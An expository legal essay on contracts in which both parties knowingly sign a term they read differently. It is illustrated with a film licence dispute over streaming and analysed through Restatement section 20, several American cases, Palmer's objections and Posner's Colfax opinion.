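# Deliberate ambiguity when both contracting parties know their meanings differ

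## What it means for both sides to know they disagree about a term

A contract is deliberately ambiguous when the two sides read a term in incompatible ways, each knows how the other reads it, and both sign anyway. Suppose the owner of a film licenses its "television rights" to a broadcaster. The owner takes "television" to mean broadcast and cable, while the broadcaster thinks it also includes internet streaming. Each tells the other this during the negotiations, neither gives way, and they sign with the wording unchanged. At first the film is shown only on cable, which both readings allow, so no dispute arises. Then the broadcaster puts the film on its streaming service, or the owner sells the streaming rights to someone else, and one side asks a court what the contract means.

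Wording of this kind is easy to find in real licences. Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai (2015), in *Constructive Ambiguity*, looked at broadcasting contracts that limit the broadcaster to "free TV", which often means channels sent over the air but can also mean the basic tier of a cable or satellite package. Another of their examples is "IPTV", which usually means television that the broadcaster delivers over its own internet infrastructure but sometimes means television over the public internet. Nothing in their examples shows that the parties had noticed the double meaning when they signed. The parties to the film licence have noticed it and discussed it, which changes the legal position considerably.

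A contract is a promise or set of promises that the law backs with a remedy or otherwise treats as a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* takes this definition from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of American contract law, which is not a statute but which courts rely on heavily. Making a contract normally requires mutual assent, the outward agreement of both parties to an exchange. The meaning a party attaches to a term is what that party takes it to mean when signing.

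Courts also ask what a party had "reason to know". Palmer (1966), in *The Effect of Misunderstanding on Contract Formation and Reformation*, quotes a draft of the second Restatement, which says a person has reason to know a fact if he has information from which someone of ordinary intelligence would infer it. If the owner had never discussed streaming with the broadcaster, but had read in its annual report that it streams every film whose television rights it buys, she would have had reason to know how it understood the term. It is less clear how strong the information must be. O'Gorman (2024), in *Contract Law and the Hand Formula*, complains that much of contract law rests on this standard and that the Restatement never adequately explains when a person meets it. That question doesn't arise for the film licence, since both parties actually know that their meanings differ.

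### Outward words and inner meanings

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a contract depends on what the parties privately intended. The subjective theory requires a meeting of minds, so a court must find out what each party meant. Under the objective theory, the court reads the parties' words and conduct as a reasonable person would. The standard illustration of the objective theory is *Embry v. Hargadine*, a 1907 Missouri case reprinted in Open Casebook's *Formation*. Embry ran the sample department of a dry-goods firm. After his yearly contract ran out, he told the firm's president that he would quit immediately unless he got another year. By Embry's account, the president replied "Go ahead, you're all right" and told him to get his salesmen out and not to worry. The appeal court held that if the president had said this and Embry took it as a renewal, there was a contract, whatever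 the president privately meant. A few years later, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a man would be bound by the usual meaning of his words even if twenty bishops proved that he had intended something else.

In *Contract as Agreement*, Solan (2007) argues that the objective theory accounts for only about half of the basic situations. Courts enforce a promise that both parties understood as one, even if an outsider would not have, and they do not enforce words that neither party understood as a promise, however much they sounded like one. Solan therefore treats actual agreement as the organising idea and the objective rule as protection for people who, like Embry, reasonably relied on what they heard. Section 201 of the Restatement, as reprinted in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, fits this account fairly well. It gives priority to a meaning that both parties attached to a term, and a court asks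 what each party knew only when their meanings differ.

The subjective and objective theories usually disagree about hidden intentions, but neither party to the film licence hid its intention. Under the subjective theory, the parties' minds have plainly not met on streaming. Under the objective theory, the outward signs include the conversations in which each party stated its reading, and a reasonable person who heard them would conclude that the parties disagreed. An observer who saw only the written licence might choose whichever sense of "television" is more usual in the trade, but would know less than either party.

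### Changing one fact at a time

The example meets four conditions, and deliberate ambiguity as defined here needs all of them:

1. The term has two readings that cannot both be right.
2. Each party holds one of them.
3. Each party knows the other's reading.
4. Both sign anyway, with the disagreement still standing.

The two readings cannot both be right where they differ, but they overlap, since the broadcaster counts as television everything the owner does. The linguist Schane, in *Ambiguity and Misunderstanding in the Law*, finds the same pattern in *Frigaliment*, a 1960 New York case about the meaning of "chicken". A Swiss buyer had ordered frozen chicken and expected young birds for broiling and frying, but the seller shipped stewing hens for the larger sizes. The seller's broad sense included the buyer's narrow one, and both were in the dictionary. The readings still conflicted over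 stewing hens, as the film parties' readings do over streaming. Because of this kind of overlap, parties can perform a contract for years without dispute before they reach the part where they differ.

If neither party knows that the other means something different, the result is an honest misunderstanding. The famous example is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), a sale of 125 bales of cotton to arrive from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, one leaving in October and one in December. The buyer meant the first and the seller meant the second. In Schane's telling, neither knew of the other's intention, so no agreement had ever existed. Palmer considers a variation in which one party means a particular *Peerless*, while the other knows nothing about either ship and does not care which one carries the goods. The parties then merely lack agreement on a detail, and Palmer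 thinks there is almost certainly a contract. The same would apply to a broadcaster that had never thought about streaming. It would have no competing interpretation, so the second condition would not be met.

If only one side knows about the disagreement, courts often hold that side to the other's meaning. If the owner learns that the broadcaster expects to stream the film and lets it sign without mentioning her own narrower reading, she may well have sold the streaming rights.

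The fourth condition fails if one party gives way before signing. If a broadcaster decides that streaming is not worth the argument and drops its claim, both parties attach the owner's meaning to the term. The contract then has that meaning, even though its wording has not changed.

### Three kinds of knowledge

People who say that both parties "knew about the ambiguity" may mean any of three things.

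Saying that both sides knew they disagreed may mean that each party knew the term was unclear. The owner's lawyer could know that people in the trade disagree about whether "television" includes streaming, but not know which view this broadcaster takes. Palmer points out that the two Restatements differ here. Under the first, of 1932, the question was whether each party knew or had reason to know that the words were ambiguous. Under the draft of the second, it was whether each knew or had reason to know the meaning that the other attached to them.

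Palmer's example is a New York case of 1920, *United States Rubber v. Silverstein*. A father had promised to pay for goods that the company sold to his son Louis. When it began selling to a second son, Moses, as well, the father wrote to ask for separate bills and added "I am good for what they buy". The company took "they" to include Moses. The father testified that he meant Louis and a sister who was in business with Louis. Anyone who could see that "they" was loose could see it from either end of the correspondence, so under the 1932 test the two sides stand or fall together, and there is no contract either way. Under the later test they can come apart: the father may have had reason to know how the company would read his letter, while the company had no reason to think of the sister. (The jury found for the company, and the court let the verdict stand.)

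Saying that both sides knew they disagreed about a term may mean that each knew the other's reading. In *Joyner v. Adams* (North Carolina, 1987; reprinted by Open Casebook), a lease excused a developer from a retroactive rent increase if he had developed the land by a certain date. The landowner took this to mean that construction of every building had begun or was ready to begin. The developer took it to mean that every lot was ready for building, with water and sewer lines in. The trial judge found that the two had meant different things and awarded the landowner $93,695.75 because the developer had drafted the clause. Both sides were experienced in real estate and had negotiated over the provision at some length, but the judge had not determined whether either knew, or had reason to know, what the other meant. The appeal court considered that finding essential and sent the case back.

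The third possibility is that each party knew that the other knew. This is easy to miss because it usually accompanies the second, but the second can occur without it. This would happen if the owner and the broadcaster had never discussed streaming, but each had obtained a leaked memo setting out the other's reading. Each would know what the other meant, believe that only it knew they disagreed, and sign expecting to surprise the other later. Section 20 of the Restatement, the rule on misunderstanding, is worded in terms of each party's knowledge of the other's meaning, and these two would satisfy that wording as fully as the parties who talked.

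In the original example, the parties get the missing knowledge from their conversation. The owner said what she meant and saw that the broadcaster had heard her, and the broadcaster did the same with her. This matters for any argument that the parties chose to leave the point open. Two people with stolen memos have not chosen anything together, whereas two people who argued about streaming and then signed have at least done something that looks like a joint decision. Neither of them can say afterwards that the other's reading surprised them.

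### Ambiguous, vague, open, incomplete and inconsistent

So far the variations have concerned what the parties knew. The wording can vary too, and the most useful sorting of unclear terms comes from the contracts scholar Duhl (2009), in *Conscious Ambiguity*, who complains that courts and commentators frequently mix them up. His five types look like this when applied to the film licence:

| Type | What it is, following Duhl | In the film licence |
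|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | A term with two meanings in context, one of which excludes the other | "Television rights", with or without streaming |
| Vague | A term with a range of meanings in context | The broadcaster will use "reasonable efforts" to promote the film |
| Open | A point that the parties leave for later agreement | The fee for a second five-year period, "to be agreed" |
| Incomplete | A contract with no provision for a situation that arises, whether or not the parties foresaw it | No clause on what happens if the broadcaster goes bankrupt |
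| Inconsistent | Two provisions that exclude each other | One clause grants streaming and another reserves it to the owner |

Duhl treats inconsistency as a kind of ambiguity but gives it its own category, mainly because it shows so well that lawyers sometimes draft ambiguous contracts on purpose.

A vague standard that both sides understand alike differs from deliberate ambiguity. The owner and the broadcaster can both accept that "reasonable efforts" has no precise boundary, and agree that a single poster is too little and a world tour too much, without either holding a reading that the other rejects. But a vague phrase can also hide a known disagreement. Duhl gives the example of a buyer that promises its "best efforts" to find financing for a purchase. If the lawyers chose those words to mask a difference between their clients over how much the buyer had to do, he remarks, the drafting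 raises some of the same issues as an ambiguous term. Similarly, if the owner had said that reasonable efforts include a billboard campaign and the broadcaster had answered that they do not, using the vague phrase anyway would be deliberate ambiguity.

Parties who leave a term open at least agree that the point is unsettled. Traditionally, if they never reached the later agreement, courts found no enforceable contract. For sales of goods, the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial statute widely enacted by American states, now lets a court supply a reasonable price unless the parties meant not to be bound without an agreed one. A film licence is not a sale of goods, but the contrast with an open term still holds. A party that writes "to be agreed" cannot later insist that the contract fixed the fee all along, whereas each party to the film licence can insist that the contract adopted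 its own position on streaming.

Silence on a term is a closer case. The official comment on section 204 of the Restatement, which deals with missing terms, recognises that parties may leave their expectations unspoken because discussion "might be unpleasant or might produce delay or impasse". That could easily be why the film parties did not discuss "television". But where a contract has no words on an essential point, the court supplies a term that is reasonable in the circumstances and does not have to choose between two meanings the parties already held.

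The line between ambiguity and vagueness is not always clear. Schane calls "chicken" in *Frigaliment* a prime example of ambiguity, while Duhl says the word was vague because it had many possible meanings in the context of that contract. Schane seems to be right, since the parties proposed exactly two senses and disputed which one governed. "Television rights" might look vague to an outsider in the same way, since it is unclear whether the term covers airlines or hotel rooms. Once the owner and the broadcaster have each declared a reading, the question between them has two possible answers.

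Many writers use "ambiguity" more broadly than this. Schane observes that lawyers generally apply it to any lack of clarity. Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai say they use it loosely, for vague, open-ended, inconsistent and incomplete provisions alike. They take their title from diplomacy, where constructive ambiguity means wording that each side can accept under its own reading. Judge Richard Posner has written of "deliberate ambiguity" where parties cannot agree on certain points and are content to take their chances on resolving them later, with or without a court. Duhl objects that the word is technically wrong there, because Posner is describing open terms. That objection is fair when the missing term is a price, but Posner's description would also fit the film licence.

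The looseness misleads when someone applies an argument about one kind of term to another. Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai credit ambiguity with saving the cost of foreseeing remote events and with letting a contract adapt to surprises. Both benefits are plausible for a vague or incomplete contract. The owner and the broadcaster, however, have already foreseen streaming and spent time arguing about it, and a court that has to choose between their two readings has much less room to adapt the contract than one applying "reasonable efforts". A third benefit they list, that ambiguity lets parties close a deal they would otherwise lose, does apply here. Duhl thinks that lawyers have a duty not to draft ambiguous terms on purpose, but he can consistently encourage open, incomplete and vague ones in certain circumstances. Evidence that loosely worded licences work well is therefore weak evidence, taken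 alone, that the owner and the broadcaster were wise to sign.

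## Why section 20 of the Restatement finds no agreement

If the owner and the broadcaster take their dispute to an American court that follows section 20 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the court will hold that they never agreed about streaming. It may hold that they have no contract at all, although both signed the licence and performed it for years.

The American Law Institute, a private body, appoints a reporter for each part of the Restatement. The reporter, usually a law professor, drafts that part and debates it with a committee of judges, practising lawyers and academics. Each section consists of a short rule, known as the black letter, followed by official comments and illustrations. Braucher, the reporter at the time, describes the drafting in *Offer and Acceptance in the Second Restatement* (1964). He writes that the comments explain the basis of each rule and warn where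 statutes or decisions depart from it.

Section 20 is not binding by itself, but California courts have used it to decide when the consent required by the state's Civil Code is missing. New Mexico has put very similar wording into its standard jury instruction on mutual assent (NMOneSource, 1991).

### The wording of sections 20 and 201

Section 20, which Open Casebook reprints, has two subsections. Under subsection (1), there is no mutual assent if the parties attach "materially different meanings" to their words or conduct and one of two further things is true:

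- (a) neither party knows, or has reason to know, what the other means; or
- (b) "each party knows or each party has reason to know" what the other means.

The film licence falls under the first half of (b).

Subsection (2) sets out when one party's meaning governs. Under (2)(a), a party's meaning governs if that party does not know that the other means something different, and the other knows what the first party means. Under (2)(b), it governs if the first party has no reason to know of a difference, and the other has reason to know what the first party means.

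Section 201 applies the two tests in section 20(2) to a particular term that the parties understood differently. The court looks at what each party knew when they made the agreement, so an email that the owner reads a year later doesn't count. If neither test is met, section 201(3) provides that neither party has to accept the other's meaning, "even though the result may be a failure of mutual assent". The word "may" leaves room for a contract that survives with neither party's meaning in it, whereas under section 20(1) there is no assent. According to the official comments to section 200, also in Open Casebook, the two sets of rules overlap because a court has to interpret the parties' words to decide both whether they have a contract and what it requires.

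The drafting is awkward when one party knows the other's meaning and the other merely has reason to know the first's. Anyone who knows a fact presumably also has reason to know it, so, read literally, (1)(b) would defeat the agreement, while (2)(a) would hold the knowing party to the other's meaning. Palmer took the 1964 draft, which has the same wording, to mean that the knowing party loses. This seems right, since (2)(a) would otherwise have very little effect. The New Mexico jury instruction is worded less carefully, since it denies mutual assent if each party "knows or has reason to know" the other's meaning. A jury that applied those words literally would release a party that had deliberately kept quiet if the other had been careless.

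Another oddity is that subsection (2)(a) sets different tests for the two parties: whether one knows of "any different meaning", and whether the other knows the actual meaning the first attached. If a term had five possible readings, someone could know that the other side disagreed without knowing which reading it held. The difference doesn't matter here because the owner and the broadcaster have only two readings between them, so either of them who learns that the other disagrees also learns which reading the other holds.

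### Nine combinations of knowledge

Each party may know the other's reading, may only have reason to know it, or may have no reason to know it. For the film licence, that gives nine results:

| | Broadcaster knows the owner's reading | Broadcaster only has reason to know it | Broadcaster has no reason to know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner knows the broadcaster's reading** | No mutual assent | Streaming included | Streaming included |
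| **Owner only has reason to know it** | Streaming excluded | No mutual assent | Streaming included |
| **Owner has no reason to know it** | Streaming excluded | Streaming excluded | No mutual assent |

The top left cell is the original example, in which the parties told each other what they meant. For the centre cell, suppose the owner has read the annual report that describes the broadcaster's streaming, and the broadcaster has read the owner's earlier licences, which all sold streaming separately. Neither has drawn the obvious conclusion that the other means something different. In the bottom right cell, neither has seen any such evidence, and they are in the same position as the cotton traders in *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*. There is no mutual assent in any of these three cases.

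Above the diagonal, the owner knows more than the broadcaster and has to let it stream the film. Perhaps one of its managers told her over lunch that the film would go on the streaming service, and she said nothing. She then loses even if the broadcaster had read her earlier licences and should have wondered about her view, because actual knowledge counts for more than carelessness. If she has only read the annual report and the broadcaster has seen nothing, she loses because of her own carelessness. Below the diagonal, the roles are reversed. The broadcaster heard her view over lunch, or should have worked it out from her earlier licences, so it can't stream the film.

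In every unequal pair, then, the less informed party gets its reading. An owner who knows about the disagreement can avoid the broadcaster's reading by speaking up before they sign, but if the broadcaster signs anyway, she only reaches the top left cell. She doesn't win her own reading by announcing it. (The Delaware case *United Rentals* concerned a party that kept silent.)

The table also gives both sides a motive to deny what they knew. If both knew, but one persuades the court that it did not, that party wins outright instead of being left with no agreement. A court will therefore want to see emails and notes of meetings. According to the comments on section 202, a party's later conduct can also be evidence that it knew or had reason to know the other's meaning, although self-serving conduct deserves no weight. If the owner let the broadcaster stream the film month after month without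 objecting, that would count against her, but years of showing it on cable would prove nothing because both readings allow that.

### Two pay deals in Merced County

A California pay dispute produced both kinds of result in a single opinion. In *Merced County Sheriff's Employee's Assn. v. County of Merced*, Franson (1987) had to interpret a county's agreements with its deputy sheriffs and its firefighters. Both agreements based raises on a survey of deputies' pay in nine other counties. The deputies thought that in the first year the county would close 90 percent of the gap between their pay and the survey average. The county thought it had promised only to bring their pay up to 90 percent of that average. A preliminary survey had put the gap at 13.66 percent, which would mean a raise of about 12.3 percent on the deputies' reading and about 2.3 percent on the county's.

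The clause applied the percentages to "the actual differential determined by the survey", and the court thought this language favoured the deputies. It added that they would win under section 20(2)(b) even if the clause was ambiguous. A deputy had asked during the negotiations what the raise would be if it took effect that day, and the county's negotiator had written out a calculation based on 90 percent of the gap. The county's lawyer had also reviewed the deputies' draft, and he replied "I should have read it more carefully" when their lawyer later pointed out the key words. The county had written out its own version but shown it only to the county board, so the deputies had no reason to know what the county meant.

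The county's lawyer knew about this dispute by the time the firefighters signed. He kept the troublesome sentence, with lower percentages, and added three more stating that the firefighters' pay would approximate a percentage of the average itself. When one of the firefighters asked why, he said it was to keep them five percent behind the deputies. At trial he gave inconsistent accounts of whether he had explained the difference between the two formulas. The appeal court found that the clause was contradictory and that both sides were at fault, so there was no mutual assent under section 20(1)(b).

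This decision belongs in the centre cell of the table. Franson compared the parties to two ships passing on a stormy sea, neither aware of what the other meant. That seems generous to the county, whose lawyer had added the sentences because he knew how the deputies had read the original one. If the court had found that he knew the firefighters read it the same way, and that they did not know what he meant, the county would have lost to them as well.

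The opinion also describes the rule a little differently from the black letter. The court says a careless party can be bound if the other side "is not equally negligent", which suggests comparing how careless each party was. Under section 20(1)(b) as written, the agreement fails whenever both parties have reason to know the other's meaning, even if one had a much clearer hint.

In *Bejmuk v. Russell* (1986), a Colorado appeals court found no valid contract because one party's meaning was as reasonable as the other's.

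Neither court found that both sides actually knew they disagreed. In *Joyner v. Adams*, the North Carolina lease case, the appeal court sent that question back to the trial judge. Actual knowledge on both sides is hard to prove when each has a reason to deny it, and proving it is often unnecessary because the result is the same if both sides had reason to know. For the film licence, the text of section 20 therefore offers more direct support than these decisions do.

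### Does equal knowledge defeat both readings?

Official comment d to section 20, which Franson cites, explains the rule in terms of fault: no contract forms if neither party is at fault or if both are equally at fault. Spelled out for the film licence, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A court may hold one party to the other's meaning only if that party was more responsible for the divergence between them.
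2. Responsibility depends on knowledge, because a party that knows of a divergence, or could work it out, can clear it up before signing.
3. The owner and the broadcaster knew equally much, so they were equally responsible.
4. The court therefore cannot hold either of them to the other's meaning.
5. Therefore they have no agreement.

Premise 1 is too strong as a general claim about contracts. Palmer gives the example of a seller who means to ask $1,000 for some property, but whose clerk telegraphs an offer of $800. A buyer who accepts without suspecting an error has a contract at $800, even if the seller was not careless and had no way of knowing what the buyer understood. The seller may sometimes be able to get the contract rescinded for mistake, but that is a separate matter. In Palmer's view, courts hold the seller to the lower price because the buyer was justified in expecting it.

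Even so, the conclusion in step 4 looks sound for the film licence, because neither party has an expectation of that kind to protect. The owner cannot say that the broadcaster led her to expect no streaming, and the broadcaster cannot say that she led it to expect streaming. "Fault" is an odd word for two people openly stating their positions. "Misunderstanding", the word in the title of section 20, also fits badly. CALI's *Misunderstanding and Mistake* describes a misunderstanding as a case in which each party's belief agrees with the facts but not with the other's belief. Usually each is also wrong about what the other believes, but the owner and the broadcaster each know what the other believes.

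Premises 2 and 3 are more doubtful, because responsibility depends on more than knowledge. Suppose the owner had proposed "television rights, excluding streaming" and the broadcaster had insisted on deleting the last two words. Both would know the same things, but the broadcaster would have done more to make the licence ambiguous. The broadcaster could answer that the owner was free to walk away. Under section 20 a court doesn't consider this argument, because it asks only what each party knew.

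The largest gap is between steps 4 and 5. If the parties are equally at fault, the court cannot use fault to choose a reading, but it might still choose one based on trade usage, the purpose of the licence or the identity of the drafter. It might also supply a reasonable term that neither party proposed, or enforce everything except the disputed part. The parties might also have accepted in advance that someone else would decide, which is close to Judge Posner's view in *Colfax*, a 1994 labour case.

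Step 5 follows from step 4 only with a further premise, such as that courts should not write contracts for people. The second Restatement contains that idea, but with a large qualification. Braucher quotes a comment in the draft that "contracts should be made by the parties, not by the courts". The comment adds that the same policy supports giving a remedy where the parties meant to contract and there is a reasonably certain basis for a remedy. The owner and the broadcaster did mean to contract. The argument therefore shows that neither can impose its meaning by pointing to the other's knowledge, but that alone does not show that they have no contract.

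### Palmer's objection

Under section 71 of the first Restatement (1932), if the parties' words had only one reasonable meaning, that meaning normally governed. What each party had reason to know mattered only if the words were ambiguous. Taken literally, this rule could produce a contract that neither party wanted. Palmer imagines a seller who means to sell a plot called Blackacre to a buyer who means to buy Whiteacre, while the document mistakenly describes Greenacre. Under section 71, they would have a contract for the sale of Greenacre.

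The drafters of the second Restatement removed the distinction between clear and ambiguous words. The American Law Institute approved the new rule in 1964 as draft section 21A, with the wording that later became section 20. The contracts scholar Arthur Corbin was a major influence. Braucher reports that, at Corbin's urging, the drafters left to later chapters the question whether a rule should depend on "ambiguity" at all. Braucher acknowledged that this made the case of the two ships rather more central than it might have been if the drafters had rigorously distinguished equivocation from vagueness. A ship's name refers to one vessel or the other, but many contract terms do not have such distinct meanings.

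Palmer agreed that the new rule removed the Greenacre problem but thought it created one at least as serious. The rule made no allowance for how clear the words were. In the telegram case, it may be that neither side has any reason to know what the other means. Under a literal reading of the draft, there would then be no contract, even though the offer plainly said $800.

He also thought the rule could be too harsh on a party that knew more. In one example, a seller means to offer Whiteacre, a logged plot worth $25,000, for $40,000, but mistakenly writes "Blackacre", the name of a timbered plot worth $100,000. The buyer notices the mistake and accepts, hoping to get Blackacre cheaply. Under the draft, the buyer has to take Whiteacre and overpay by $15,000. Palmer agreed that the buyer should not get Blackacre, but saw no reason to give the seller a windfall. He preferred estoppel, a doctrine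 that stops people from denying what their conduct led others to believe, because a court could use it only where the result was fair.

Palmer used *United States Rubber v. Silverstein*, in which a father wrote that he was "good for what they buy", as an example of a dispute where the degree of ambiguity matters. Nothing before the letter had suggested to the father that the company expected him to guarantee the second son's purchases. One might well conclude that neither side had reason to know what the other meant. The draft would then give the company nothing, even though "they" fitted the company's reading better and the father had chosen the word. The court let the jury decide what the letter meant in all the circumstances, which Palmer thought was closer to how judges really work.

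Palmer also looked at a group of New York decisions that repeated the "reason to know" formula, which goes back to a rule of the eighteenth-century theologian William Paley. In every one, the court had read the promise against the party who supplied the words. Some judges had also considered the purpose of the contract or tried to avoid a one-sided result. Palmer suspected that a judge might say a party had "reason to know" simply because the words favored the other side's reading strongly enough.

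This is a good objection to the centre and bottom right cells of the table, but a weaker one to the top left cell. Suppose nine people in ten in the film business take "television" to exclude streaming. Palmer's approach would probably let the owner hold the broadcaster to that usual sense if she had assumed that it agreed, but she knew that it did not. Palmer says that someone who hears a seller offer a "horse", and knows that the seller means a cow, cannot enforce a sale of the horse, because nobody misled him. The owner's position is similar, except that the broadcaster made no slip. It knew the usual sense and signed anyway, so she can at least argue that it took the risk that a court would prefer that sense.

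### What happens to the licence

Section 20(1) applies only if the difference in meaning is material. The opinion in *Konic International Corporation v. Spokane Computer Services, Inc.* explains that in the two-ships case, the sailing times differed so much that neither trader was willing to accept the other's ship. If streaming were worth one percent of the licence fee, the owner and the broadcaster would very likely still have a contract, and neither would be held to the other's view on streaming. If the broadcaster would have paid only half as much without streaming, the difference is plainly material.

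A material misunderstanding prevents a contract from forming, so there is nothing to rescind and neither side can sue for breach. The Colorado court in *Bejmuk v. Russell* held that there was no contract. Courts do not always go that far. In the Merced case, Franson sent the firefighters' pay clause back for renegotiation but left the rest of their agreement in place.

A court could also uphold the film licence by supplying a reasonable term under section 204, the rule on missing terms, but it is unlikely to do so for the owner and the broadcaster. According to a draft comment that Braucher quotes, a court is less likely to supply a term on a matter the parties have fought over than on one that comes up only as an afterthought.

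Striking out the disputed term may also favour one side in practice. The court declines to choose between the two meanings, but one party can still end up with everything its own meaning would have given it. A broadcaster needs permission to stream a film, so if the licence covers cable and there is no agreement about streaming, the broadcaster has no permission, which is what the owner wanted. Similarly, the firefighters presumably stayed on their old pay until the county agreed to a new formula.

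If the whole licence fails, the court has to decide what is owed for the years of cable broadcasts. The Uniform Commercial Code has a rule for sales of goods in which the parties did not intend to be bound without an agreed price and never agreed on one. The buyer returns the goods or, if that is impossible, pays their reasonable value, and the seller refunds whatever the buyer has paid. A court could apply the same idea to the licence. Since a broadcast can't be returned, the broadcaster would owe the reasonable value of the cable showings, and the owner would refund anything she had received beyond that. The agreed fee would be the natural evidence of value, but the broadcaster will say the fee covered both cable and streaming, and the owner will say it covered only cable.

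## The rival view that both sides have agreed to let a tribunal decide

Under section 20, the owner and the broadcaster never agreed about streaming. Posner (1994), in *Colfax Envelope Corp. v. Local No. 458-3M*, argued instead that people who sign wording they can see is unclear do have a contract, and that by signing they accept that a court or arbitrator will decide what the unclear part means. If he is right, the film licence is binding, and either the owner or the broadcaster may be held to a reading it rejected.

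### Three men or four

Colfax made envelopes, and seventeen of its employees, all represented by the union, did its printing. It had two presses for sheets 78 inches wide. One printed in four colours, and the other could print in five, but Colfax usually ran it with four. Because it had so few printing employees, Colfax didn't bother to take part in collective bargaining. An association of Chicago printing firms negotiated with the union, which then sent Colfax a summary of the changes. If Colfax was satisfied with them, it signed. Otherwise, it could bargain for itself.

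The agreements fixed a minimum crew for each type of press. From 1987 to 1991, a four-colour press needed three men if its sheets were 45 to 50 inches wide and four men if they were wider. Colfax therefore had to put four men on each press, and a fifth on the rare occasions when it printed in five colours.

The summary for 1991 contained the line "4C 60" Press--3 Men", meaning a four-colour, 60-inch press. Charles Patten, Colfax's president, took it to cover presses of 60 inches and over, which would then need only three men. Union members had told the company that it would really like the changes, and he signed. The first copy of the full agreement then arrived with a typing error that supported his reading. Patten refused to sign the corrected copy, which required three men for presses between 45 and 60 inches and four for anything larger, leaving Colfax's position unchanged.

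Colfax sued for a declaration that it had no contract, because the two sides had never agreed on crew sizes, which it called an essential term. The union asked the court to order arbitration under a clause covering disputes about the "application or interpretation" of the agreement. The union read the line in the summary as raising the top of the old three-man range from 50 inches to 60. The trial judge read the line a third way, as referring only to 60-inch presses. She thought this was unambiguous and ruled for the union.

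Posner upheld the order to arbitrate but did not agree that the line had only one possible meaning. Colfax could still argue for its own reading before the arbitrator, but it could not withdraw from the agreement on the ground that the union had read the line differently.

### The argument from accepted risk

Posner rejected the idea that a contract requires a literal meeting of minds. Most contract disputes arise over something the parties failed to foresee, and so never agreed on, yet courts interpret those contracts rather than undo them. He would let parties out when a term reasonably looks clear to each of them but is not, as with the two ships called *Peerless*. Similarly, in *Konic*, a seller quoted "fifty-six twenty", meaning $5,620, and the buyer honestly thought the price was $56.20. Colfax had less excuse, because the summary mentioned a 60-inch press and Colfax owned 78-inch presses.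 A reasonable person in Patten's position would have seen that the union or an arbitrator might read the line differently.

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Both sides signed, and so showed that they meant to be bound.
2. Each could see that someone might read the wording against it.
3. A tribunal had authority to choose between the readings.
4. Someone who gambles on a tribunal's choice cannot cancel the contract after losing.
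5. So the contract stands, and the tribunal decides what it means.

Signing shows that a party means to be bound, and the film parties confirmed this by performing for years, but it is less clear what they meant to be bound to. Suppose the broadcaster had said only that it thought "television" included streaming. That is close to predicting how a court would read the word, and a party can sign on the basis of a prediction that turns out to be wrong. Now suppose the broadcaster had said it would not take the licence without streaming, and the owner had replied that she would not sell streaming at any price. Each would have refused the other's terms on a point that matters to the whole deal. When they signed, they might both have dropped their refusals and agreed to accept whatever a court decided, or they might both still have refused and hoped the question would never come up. Posner's argument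 depends on the first explanation, which the signatures alone don't establish. A fee between the usual prices with and without streaming would be fairly good evidence for it.

Colfax and the film parties differ most in whether each side saw the danger. Patten doesn't look much like a gambler. He seems to have believed that he was getting a smaller crew, and Posner found only that a reasonable person would have noticed the problem. On those facts Patten was careless, whereas someone who buys a lottery ticket knows that it may lose. A rule from American government contracting suits a careless party better. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ambiguities*, an archived page of its civil litigation manual, a "glaring" ambiguity puts a reasonable contractor on notice that something is wrong. Such a rule can be applied against a contractor without pretending that it placed a bet. The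 owner and the broadcaster, however, each heard the other's reading and signed anyway. "Gamble" describes them much better than it describes Colfax, so on this point Posner's argument is stronger for deliberate ambiguity than for the case he was deciding.

Colfax and the union had always sent their disputes to arbitration. The film licence has no arbitration clause, so the parties would have to rely on a court. Posner treated courts and arbitrators alike here, since both settle what ambiguous contracts mean as part of their work. This is somewhat circular, because whether the film parties gambled on a court's choice depends on whether courts choose between the parties' meanings in cases like theirs. If they signed in a state whose courts follow section 20 to the letter, a well-advised party would have expected the court to find no agreement, and its gamble would have included that outcome.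 An arbitration clause would make Posner's account more convincing, because the parties would at least have named someone to choose.

The rule against cancelling a lost bet is the most persuasive part of the argument. Without it, a party could wait for the ruling, keep the contract if it won and leave if it lost. Posner called this "Heads I win, tails you lose". Section 20(1)(b) offers the same exit to both parties, which is fairer between them but makes the ruling worthless, because whoever lost would leave. Still, Posner overstated what had happened when he wrote that Colfax "threw the dice, and lost". No arbitrator had yet ruled on the crew sizes. Colfax had lost only its attempt to avoid arbitration, and a party that asks whether it is bound before anyone has interpreted the term isn't obviously trying to have it both ways. (Colfax did have a motive, since it was under competitive pressure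 and wanted better terms.)

### Does Colfax contradict section 20?

Posner cited section 20(1), with apparent approval, for cases in which neither side was to blame for a misunderstanding or both were equally to blame. His example of equal blame is *Balistreri*, a California case about parents who pledged property to secure a loan to their son. The lender's covering letter referred to their house in Sebastopol, but the deed listed their home in Petaluma. The parents should have read the deed, and the lender should have written a better letter. The court found no meeting of minds. One could describe Colfax in much the same way, because the union sent a muddled summary and Patten didn't query it.

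Whether the two rules conflict depends on what the union should have known about Colfax's reading, which Posner did not decide. If Colfax had reason to know the union's reading and the union had no reason to know Colfax's, the union wins under the table of knowledge in the last section. There is then a contract, as Posner held, but it already includes the union's reading, so the arbitrator has nothing to choose. If each had reason to know the other's reading, there was no assent under section 20(1)(b), and Posner's result is wrong by that standard. The union represented the men who worked on Colfax's 78-inch presses, so it might well have guessed that Patten would search the summary for good news about them.

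Both sides may also have seen that the wording was unclear without being able to tell how the other understood it. Section 20(1)(a) would then leave them without an agreement, as would the first Restatement, under its older test of whether the parties knew of the ambiguity itself. For Posner, by contrast, a patent ambiguity is the reason the parties remain bound by the contract.

In Colfax, nobody found that each side knew the other's reading, so the case is not a decision about deliberate ambiguity. A court could reach the same result on those facts by blaming Colfax alone. But Posner reasoned more broadly, writing that parties commonly signify agreement to a term "to which each party attaches a different meaning", and that those who accept a patently ambiguous term submit to a tribunal's interpretation of it. That reasoning covers the film licence, for which section 20(1)(b) leads to the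 opposite result.

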